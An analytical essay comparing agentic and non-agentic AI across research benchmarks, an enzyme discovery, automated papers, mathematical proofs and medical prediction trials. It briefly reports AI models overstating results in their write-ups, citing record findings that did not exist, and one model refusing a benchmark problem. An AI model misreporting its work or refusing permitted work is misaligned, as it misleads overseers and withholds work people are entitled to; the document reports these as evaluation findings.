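The entrant, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to do next. The Researcher reads the report and designs another experiment. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must reject it rather than fill the gap. Two other language models check the messages in each direction, and another answers questions about the Coder's progress. Each attempt had 40 hours of compute time on one NVIDIA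 H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

This design separates judgement from execution. If one agent did everything, its results would also depend on its coding, since a programming error could make a good idea fail and fast code could make a mediocre one succeed. With the same Coder for everyone, differences in results should come mainly from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

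The human entrants were 24 experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They worked with the same Coder and computing budget and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant research. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard.

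The study measured how much computing the model needed to match a human score. If the best expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. If the model never reached the expert's score, the study instead measured how soon the expert had passed the model's final score.

| Researcher | Efficiency relative to the best expert | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
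| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, though the interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed its multiplier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Its lead in final scores was much smaller, as by the end of the budget it had improved on a weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert had. So it mostly reached good solutions sooner, rather than finding far better ones.

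The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Yet none of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' final solutions, most of which combined known methods. The experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A scaffold could correct this by automatically repeating every experiment that gave a promising result.

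These problems are easier to check than much of frontier AI research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and a run needs only one chip. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. TasteVal also assigns every entrant a problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose one worth solving.

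### A non-agentic entrant

TasteVal shows that a language model can choose experiments very well without writing or running their code, but it doesn't show that the model needs goals to do so. Every leading entrant was a reward-trained model told to get the highest possible score, in a loop where it could search the web, keep notes and cancel experiments. No entrant lacked these features, so the 2.3 figure, which compares an agent with people, doesn't measure the capability gap between agents and non-agentic AI.

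The test still relied on an agent, the Coder, which writes programs, finds errors and tries again, all of which would take a person time. But having one agent both design and run the experiments had no measurable benefit for efficiency. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did both, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder. The single agent did cost about half as much in fees.

One possible non-agentic system to compare is the same model, queried afresh at each step. A script would give it the problem and all the results so far, ask what to try next, pass the answer to the Coder and delete the conversation. A person could do the same by copying and pasting. The model would have no memory of its own and couldn't decide when to stop, but its answers would still determine what happened next.

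Jaffe and Sherburn built something close to this for older models that couldn't use tools reliably. On every turn, a program showed the model the problem and the history of experiments and asked it to write the next one. In preliminary tests, the reasoning models o1 and o3 did equally well in this arrangement and in the standard one. This is the best evidence in TasteVal that the extra freedom of the standard arrangement added little. However, both models were less than a tenth as efficient as the best expert, and a stronger model may use that freedom better. Opus 5.5, for example, cancelled between one and two experiments per run, which saves computing that a model would waste if it had to wait for the next question.

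An oracle could also use some of what helps the newest models. Opus 5.0's efficiency rose as it generated more text while reasoning, from 0.58 at its lowest setting to 1.29 at its highest. A single answer can include a long chain of reasoning, so the script could allow more of it.

Some people would call such an entrant agentic. Ferreira and colleagues use "agent" even for a model that receives a fresh prompt with the trial history and returns one set of numbers. The entrant would also still be a model trained with rewards, and asking it for the experiment most likely to win would put a goal in the prompt.

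In a stricter entrant, the model would only list 50 possible experiments and estimate the score of each, with an uncertainty. A script would then use expected improvement to choose one, as in the example of the three recipes. This depends on good predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming that the last score would repeat and the smallest error that random variation allows. A model without reward training might also list worse experiments than a model with it.

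Neither comparison would be expensive. At $282 a run, six attempts by Opus 5.5 at each of the seven problems it accepts would cost about $12,000. Running this set once with the model's usual freedom and once with a script supplying the questions would show how much the freedom helps. Repeating the test with a model that has had no reward training would show how much the goals help.

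## Research systems that work from question to finding

TasteVal gave every entrant a problem to solve and a Coder to run the experiments. In most research, someone also has to find the question, collect the material, notice what is odd about it and decide when a result is good enough to report. Several groups have now given agents whole projects like this. If such projects need agents, a model that only answers questions should have trouble matching an agent's results, even with a person to carry out its suggestions and type in what happened. That person could replace an agent's access to computers and laboratories, but every exchange takes time, so how well this works depends largely on how many exchanges a project needs.

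### Anthropic's enzyme finding

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from a biology group it had formed that spring. According to its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude agents found an enzyme system beside an array of repeated DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used for gene editing, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, so a similar pattern is interesting even before anyone knows what it does.

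The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The system also has an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats and a partner gene next to the enzyme's gene. It has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues make the case for using agents. Databases now hold billions of protein sequences and double every four years. Biologists search them with programs that look for relatives of known systems and sort the results by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything unusual in a way nobody anticipated. An expert reading the sequences might notice it, but no expert can read more than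 a tiny fraction of them.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The team requested the search, and agents running Claude Mythos 5 conducted it. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as the search progressed. In 21.5 hours they used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

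An agent found ART during a detour from its original task. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's recognition of the pattern to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

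### What people contributed and what they confirmed

People chose the type of enzyme, wrote the brief and reviewed the reports. Anthropic's announcement limited the scientists' involvement to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but they also had a role in the later analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), an anonymous but well-referenced blog post, quotes the technical report as saying that in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave what seems a fairer account than the announcement when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

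The checks so far show that the array is active. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published measurements of a *Staphylococcus* phage show that these could account for up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody at Anthropic knows what the system does for the phage.

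Many biologists thought the word "discovery" was premature. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. But Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who read the report before publication, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

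Who found ART first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

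If Mestre is right about the dates, a small group of people had already spotted the pattern without 949 agent sessions, which weakens the case that only agents could have found ART. The search would still have value, because the agents covered in a day a database that no group could read.

### Replacing the agents with a go-between

A predictor was enough to recognize what was unusual about this stretch of DNA. If a biologist had pasted it into a chat window and asked what stood out, the answer would probably have been similar. Picking that stretch out of 200,000 clusters for the model to examine was harder.

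A person could have relayed the agents' commands by copying each one to a computer and pasting back the output. If each session contained 40 commands and each command took a minute to relay, the 949 sessions would have taken about 630 hours, or 16 working weeks. Anthropic's agents took less than a day. A laboratory could spend 16 weeks on an important result, but would be unlikely to do so for a search that might find nothing. Relaying commands would also remove only the agents' direct access to computers, since the model would still choose every step, including where to look.

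A fixed scaffold could also make that judgement. It would extract the DNA around each enzyme, ask the model to rate how unusual it was, and pass the highest-rated cases to a biologist. Dividing the same 215.6 million tokens among 200,000 clusters would leave about 1,080 for each, probably too few for the model to read the DNA and think about it. Dividing them among the 3,564 candidate partner families would leave about 60,000 for each, which should be plenty. But ART was found during a detour, so a shortlist drawn up beforehand might not have included it.

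An even simpler rule would have been to scan all the DNA for repeats, which ordinary software has done for decades. To choose that rule without knowing the answer, a biologist would have had to list repeats among dozens of other things that might be odd. The agents' freedom to follow a lead probably helped here, but Anthropic didn't run a scaffold with the same model and budget, so the finding doesn't show how large the capability gap is.

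### People inside the loop

An earlier system, Robin, already relied on go-betweens. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built it from several language-model agents. Some searched the literature and another analysed data. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described its first project, in which they asked it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

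Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested the first drugs on cultured cells and returned the data. Robin analysed the data, picked out a drug that blocks a protein called ROCK, and suggested measuring how that drug changes gene activity in the cells. People ran this experiment too, and the analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. The project's most promising drug was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from conception to submitted paper.

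Experiments on cells take days or weeks, so handing over the results added almost nothing to the total time. Robin's code also fixed the order of the main stages. The agents had some freedom within a stage, such as choosing which papers to look up, but a researcher advised by an oracle could have done those searches, probably adding a few weeks. Robin is therefore better evidence for closed loops, and for models that know a large literature, than for self-directed agents. The medical evidence is also modest. The drug worked on cells in a dish, and nobody compared Robin's choices with those of an eye specialist who had the same number of tests.

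### Two rejected papers

In Anthropic's search and Robin's project, people looked at promising outputs afterwards. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) fixed the questions in advance and reported the results regardless of outcome. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question, and researchers who had written the papers graded the results as conference reviewers. These graders had spent months on the same problems.

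One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, additional money for computing, and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other instances of the model and ask AI tools to review its drafts.

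The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, as well as surveying the literature. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. So the agents could come up with sensible ideas and carry out experiments, but they failed at the decisions in between, such as how much evidence to collect, which results to believe and when to start again.

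The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signals of that kind. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, compared this to a "proof by example". Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, rejected it after a weak test, and did the same with the next, so they ended up with their least interesting one.

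Feedback didn't help much. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A scaffold could prevent some of these mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues set a rule that the agent couldn't start writing for 48 hours, but they allowed another instance of the model to lift it if it judged the exploration sufficient. Code could enforce the full 48 hours and require a larger dataset before the agent abandons any idea, but it couldn't determine which idea deserved the extra time.

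A researcher might have done that in three hours, by reading the log for half an hour on each of the six days, and could then have sent the agent back to the two untested methods. Nobody tried this, so we can only guess whether it would have rescued either paper. But the agents most needed help with a handful of decisions, which a go-between can make without slowing a project down. The agents already did the thousands of routine steps well, and a person would be a serious bottleneck there.

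Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have come out since and may handle these decisions better.

Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five papers, each starting from a broad research area, with no research input from people along the way. AI reviewers rated the papers as good or borderline for a workshop, a less selective venue than a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced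 changed with the one or two sentences a person wrote to set its area.

### A method the models did not find

Measured performance gains are harder to dispute than reviewers' judgments, which can be unfair. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

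These agents fell far short even though they could run their own experiments and measure the results. Adding a go-between would have slowed them down without making them more inventive. The result also fits TasteVal, where models reached good scores faster than experts but produced nothing new to the literature. Agents currently seem much better at improving known ideas than at finding the one new idea that accounts for most of a gain.

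Nobody tested whether a non-agentic system would have found the method, though a model that lists 50 ideas in a single answer draws on the same knowledge. An agent's main advantage is that it can learn from each experiment, but in Epoch's test that learning accounted for at most 15% of the gain.

### Ideas from a fixed procedure

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) provides some direct evidence about ideas that models write without acting as agents. Si, Yang and Hashimoto built a scaffold that retrieved papers on a topic, asked a language model for 4,000 short ideas, removed duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. Specialists in language processing wrote competing ideas, and other specialists scored both sets without knowing which was which. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones,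 and scored slightly lower for feasibility.

The advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas out. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same group randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

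A study in June 2026 collected ratings of model-written ideas on a far larger scale, with 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. A sample this large makes it much less likely that a difference between models is due to chance. But the ratings measure how promising an idea looks to an expert, and the follow-up by Si's group showed that this can be a poor predictor of the outcome. A model may write ideas in seconds, in one exchange and without a loop, but a person may then need 100 hours to test one of them.

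### The cost of checking

The value of a system's ideas therefore depends on how long it takes to recognise the good ones. If a share *p* of its results are right and each check takes time *t*, the average checking time per correct result is *t*/*p*. If one result in a hundred is right and a computer can check each in a minute, finding a correct one takes 100 minutes of computing on average. If each check instead takes an expert two days, as a careful review of a research paper might, finding a correct one takes an average of 200 days of expert time.

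Unreliable checks make this worse. If an AI reviewer passed every good paper and 5% of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 papers, 10 of them good, it would pass those 10 and about 50 bad ones. Only one in six of the papers it passed would be good. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected nearly everything, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one.

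Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* says that AI discoveries have been concentrated in fields where results can be checked quickly, such as mathematics, while checks in the life sciences are slower and more expensive. In the binder project, the agents finished their designs in a day or two, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that physical testing still takes weeks, no matter what software is used.

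Better predictions can reduce the number of designs a laboratory has to test. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the typical success rate for designed binders, which means testing 7 to 10 designs for each one that works. Claude's designs had a 27% success rate, which means testing fewer than four. Much of this saving could come from a predictor that ranks designs well, since the laboratory runs the same tests however the designs were chosen.

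### Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and accepts it only if every step follows. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) accompanied a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. This order suggests that Lean was used to confirm a finished argument and not to guide the search for it, although the models may have gone through many drafts first.

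A smaller proof from January 2026 shows more clearly how the work can be divided. Erdős problem 728 concerns when certain products of factorials divide one another. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Nat Sothanaphan credits the solution to two AI systems that Kevin Barreto operated together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Barreto was the go-between for the two systems, so the model did not solve the problem in a single run or work alone in a loop with the proof checker.

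The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that users of the website that collects Erdős's problems had needed to reconstruct the intended version of this one. Lean can check only whether a proof is correct, so it took a small amount of human judgement to establish that the theorem was the one people wanted.

The exchanges between the two systems were few enough for a person to handle, but Aristotle's own search for a formal proof can take many more, because it tries steps and has Lean check them. If a proof needed 5,000 checks and a person spent a minute relaying each, the job would take 83 hours. A short script can relay them in almost no time, and it needs no goal beyond passing Lean's error messages back to the model until none are left. In mathematics, a fixed script can therefore run the loop, and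 a person is useful mainly for deciding what to ask.

Lean can check millions of practice proofs without human help, which makes it easy to train the model inside the scaffold with rewards, as in Go. Developers have relied heavily on this training, so AI's success in mathematics supports Branwen's case for reinforcement learning even where a person or a script could run the loop. Separating the effect of the training from that of the scaffold and checker would require giving a model trained only to predict text the same scaffold, checker and amount of computing, then counting how many of the same theorems it proved.

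## Diagnosis from a complete record

Doctors have nothing like Lean to check a diagnosis, but for some of their work all the evidence is available before they start. A radiologist reads a finished X-ray, and a hospital can use a record it already holds to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Someone has already done two of the four jobs in the fever example, choosing the evidence and carrying out the tests. An agent can therefore beat a predictor only by judging the same evidence better, either because reward training improved its judgement or because it makes better use of its thinking time.

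### One reader or two

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, tested a predictor on this kind of task. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that European guidelines recommend two readers because the second catches some cancers the first misses, about 0.44 more per 1,000 women according to one meta-analysis. But many countries are short of breast radiologists.

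The software, Transpara, comes from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, in which over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers were marked. It gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. Under the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the radiologists call the woman back for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

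The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image without them. They made all the decisions about whom to call back.

Earlier studies of the same software had found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in examinations scoring 10. The rule therefore gives a second reading to the tenth of women who have most of these cancers. On average, each woman should need 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% fewer.

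Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported an actual saving of 44.2% and more cancers detected. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, also counted the cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
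|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported screening would not lead to over 20% more of these later cancers, and it succeeded. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that interval includes 1, meaning no difference, the trial didn't show that AI reduces later cancers.

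Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table work out to only about 11 fewer cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, although about half of those were the most aggressive grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

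Transpara is non-agentic on both conditions. Its developers fitted it to biopsy results, and it scores one examination at a time. The rule for using the score can be stated in three sentences. MASAI didn't test an agent, so it doesn't measure the capability gap, but it is hard to see what an agent would have added. The score already works well for choosing which images need a second reader, and a script could fetch every woman's earlier mammograms. The trial also can't show why radiologists found the extra cancers. The reason may have been the marks, the instruction about the top 1%, or radiologists looking harder at images with high scores.

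Removing the radiologist doesn't require an agent either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 93% to 104%). Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Branwen's economic argument for removing people may well apply to screening, but a predictor and a threshold are enough to replace them.

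Doctors using a model can also do worse than the model alone. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Hospital records

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional models trained for the task, single language models, and groups of language models that discuss each case on the same medical tasks. In one set of tests, the systems predicted from hospital records whether a patient would die or would return to hospital within 30 days. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American patients, and from COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China.

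XGBoost, one of the conventional models, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. AdaCare is a neural network designed for measurements taken over time. ColaCare imitates a meeting of hospital specialists, each played by a copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| System | Deaths, MIMIC-IV | Readmissions, MIMIC-IV | Deaths, Tongji |
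|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCare | 0.943 | 0.823 | 0.990 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.627 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.840 | 0.739 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.769 | 0.627 | 0.897 |
| ColaCare (group using DeepSeek-V3) | 0.829 | 0.689 | 0.893 |

AdaCare beat every language model and every group of them on all three tasks. When comparing a MIMIC-IV patient who died with one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk 94% of the time, compared with 83% for ColaCare and 77% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Discussion between the models seems to have helped ColaCare on MIMIC-IV, but it still predicted deaths less well than GPT-4o answering once, and discussion didn't help on the Tongji data. Each test used only 200 patients, so even the gain on MIMIC-IV deaths may be partly luck.

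XGBoost did well on the Tongji patients and badly on MIMIC-IV, probably because it was given only each patient's latest visit, while AdaCare was given every visit. With better inputs, this type of model is very good at the task. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) gave LightGBM, a closely related model, counts of everything recorded in the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. Its AUROC for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV was 0.953, compared with 0.827 for the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

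The conventional models had an advantage in these comparisons because they had learned from the outcomes of many past patients at the same hospital, while the language models had no such training. That advantage can disappear when examples are scarce. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that returns a probability in a single pass, without writing any text. It scored 0.926 on predicting hospital deaths, while XGBoost, with at most 1,000 past admissions to learn from, scored 0.902. The difference could be due to chance, and the language model had also trained on doctors' notes from the same database. But the result makes sense, because only two or three patients in a hundred died, so 1,000 admissions contain about 25 deaths to learn from. XGBoost was clearly better at predicting whether the emergency department would admit a patient (0.809 against 0.745), which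 depends more on how each hospital works.

MedJev greatly overestimated patients' risk of dying, giving them an average chance of 31% when 2.6% died. A correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted to between 50 and 200 local patients, removed most of the error without changing how MedJev ranked patients. A hospital that acts when predicted risk crosses a threshold would need this correction.

Language models can also match models such as LightGBM and XGBoost if developers train them on records and outcomes. Shin and Kim's own system, which connects a small language model to a program that encodes the record, averaged 0.879 over three tasks, compared with 0.864 for LightGBM. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports that tEHR-Mistral-7B made better yes-or-no predictions than XGBoost on all four of its MIMIC-IV tasks. So training on relevant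 outcomes seems to matter more than the type of model, and neither type has to choose actions.

### When reasoning helps

Language models did much better on exam questions. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, DeepSeek-V3 got 77.5% right when it answered immediately and 87.3% when it first wrote out its reasoning. When it did this several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 89.9%. The best group discussion scored 85.3%, slightly worse than pooling repeated answers, which is the fairest comparison.

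On multiple-choice questions about research abstracts, the best group scored 83.9% and the pooled answers scored 83.4%. When they had to write the answer themselves, groups scored at most 82 out of 100, compared with 91 for a single immediate answer, with another language model as the judge. On questions about pathology images, a conventional model trained for the task got 91.4% right and the best group got 75.9%.

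But reasoning made risk estimates worse. When Shin and Kim asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason step by step before predicting deaths, its AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.678. This is probably because an exam question has a chain of clues leading to one answer, while a patient's risk depends on dozens of weak signals that a model can't weigh precisely in a written argument. Such an argument also tends to end in a firm yes or no, which leaves many patients with nearly the same score.

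Shin and Kim then tested whether rewards could fix this. After being trained to imitate written explanations, their system averaged only 0.658 over the three tasks. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for citing findings that were in the record, raised this to 0.866. A version that answered directly, with no reasoning and no rewards, scored 0.873, so the rewards made up for nearly all of the loss from training on explanations but did not improve on direct answers.

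This is close to the comparison needed here, since both versions read the same records and started from the same language model. But it covers only one training run of a small model. The system's explanations were also a poor guide to its judgement. After the reward training, 44% of the findings it cited still matched nothing in the patient's record. When Shin and Kim hid the entries it had cited, its answers changed about as much as when they hid other entries.

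MedAgentBoard provides a larger but rougher comparison. The reward-trained DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on both MIMIC-IV tasks and worse on the Tongji patients.

### The cost of a consultation

On these tasks, the models in MedAgentBoard's "multi-agent" groups only exchanged messages with each other. They couldn't question a patient, order a test or look anything up, and a fixed scaffold set when each one spoke. The results are therefore better evidence about elaborate deliberation than about pursuing goals. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

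Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with 2026 models. The nearest study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026), tested three kinds of group on three tasks with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The groups beat a single model in 23 of 36 comparisons, mostly by small margins. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's score rose from 87.5% to 89.5% on 200 exam questions, or four more correct answers. The largest gain among the best results was on a harder task, finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 0.415 to 0.497 out of 1.

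Jang and colleagues also counted false or unsupported claims in the models' reasoning. Discussion clearly reduced them in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly increased them in eight, across the other three models. The study may overstate the groups' advantage over a single model, because the single model answered only once and had its reasoning mode turned off. *MedMASLab* (2026), which tested groups on four sizes of an older model, suggests that this advantage may level off or shrink as the underlying models improve.

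Discussion is also slow. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) timed GPT-4o on MedQA questions in *ConfAgents*. A single answer took 2.1 seconds and was right 48.6% of the time, while a ColaCare discussion took 98.3 seconds and was right 60.8% of the time. That delay hardly matters for one hospital patient, but running one discussion for each of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group would take about 1,450 hours of computing.

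ConfAgents reduces the delay by consulting only on doubtful questions, which it identifies with a statistical rule. The rule's cutoff comes from similar questions with known answers. Suppose the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.30 in about 90% of them. For a new question, the system then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one remains and the system answers at once. If it gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, two remain and the system calls in specialist models, which search a medical manual and report back.

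In the main test with GPT-4o, ConfAgents scored 80.2% on MedQA in an average of 9 seconds, about the same as ColaCare's 79.9% in 57 seconds. Showing the model a few worked examples raised its score from 56.8% to 72.4% in about one second, which is two-thirds of the improvement ConfAgents achieved. Worked examples didn't help DeepSeek-V3, though, while ConfAgents raised its score by ten points. ConfAgents determines whether a question needs more reasoning by comparing a few probabilities with a cut-off, so that step doesn't require an agent.

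### Tasks that produce new evidence

Groups most clearly outperformed a single language model on MedAgentBoard's data-analysis tasks, such as building a model from hospital records and reporting how well it works. The single language model wrote a program from a description of the data, while the groups could also run code. On modelling tasks with the Tongji data, the single model got one of 12 right and produced no result on six. OpenManus, the best group there, got five right and produced no result on one. The groups were mainly better at completing the work, and most of their solutions still had faults. On simpler jobs, such as extracting figures from MIMIC-IV, the single model did as well as the best group, with 83% correct.

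In these tasks the evidence is incomplete at the start, because running a program reveals new evidence, such as an error message or an implausible result. A closed loop helps for the same reason it helps with proofs in Lean. The comparison doesn't show whether discussion between models added anything, since only the groups could run code. A script that ran the single model's program and returned the errors might have closed much of the gap, but Zhu and colleagues didn't include one.

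### What an agent could add

When the record is fixed, the best possible estimate of a patient's risk of death is the share of patients with the same record who die. An agent can't work out from the record which of those patients will die. It can do better than a predictor only by estimating that share more accurately, which it could do by looking up relevant knowledge or thinking for longer.

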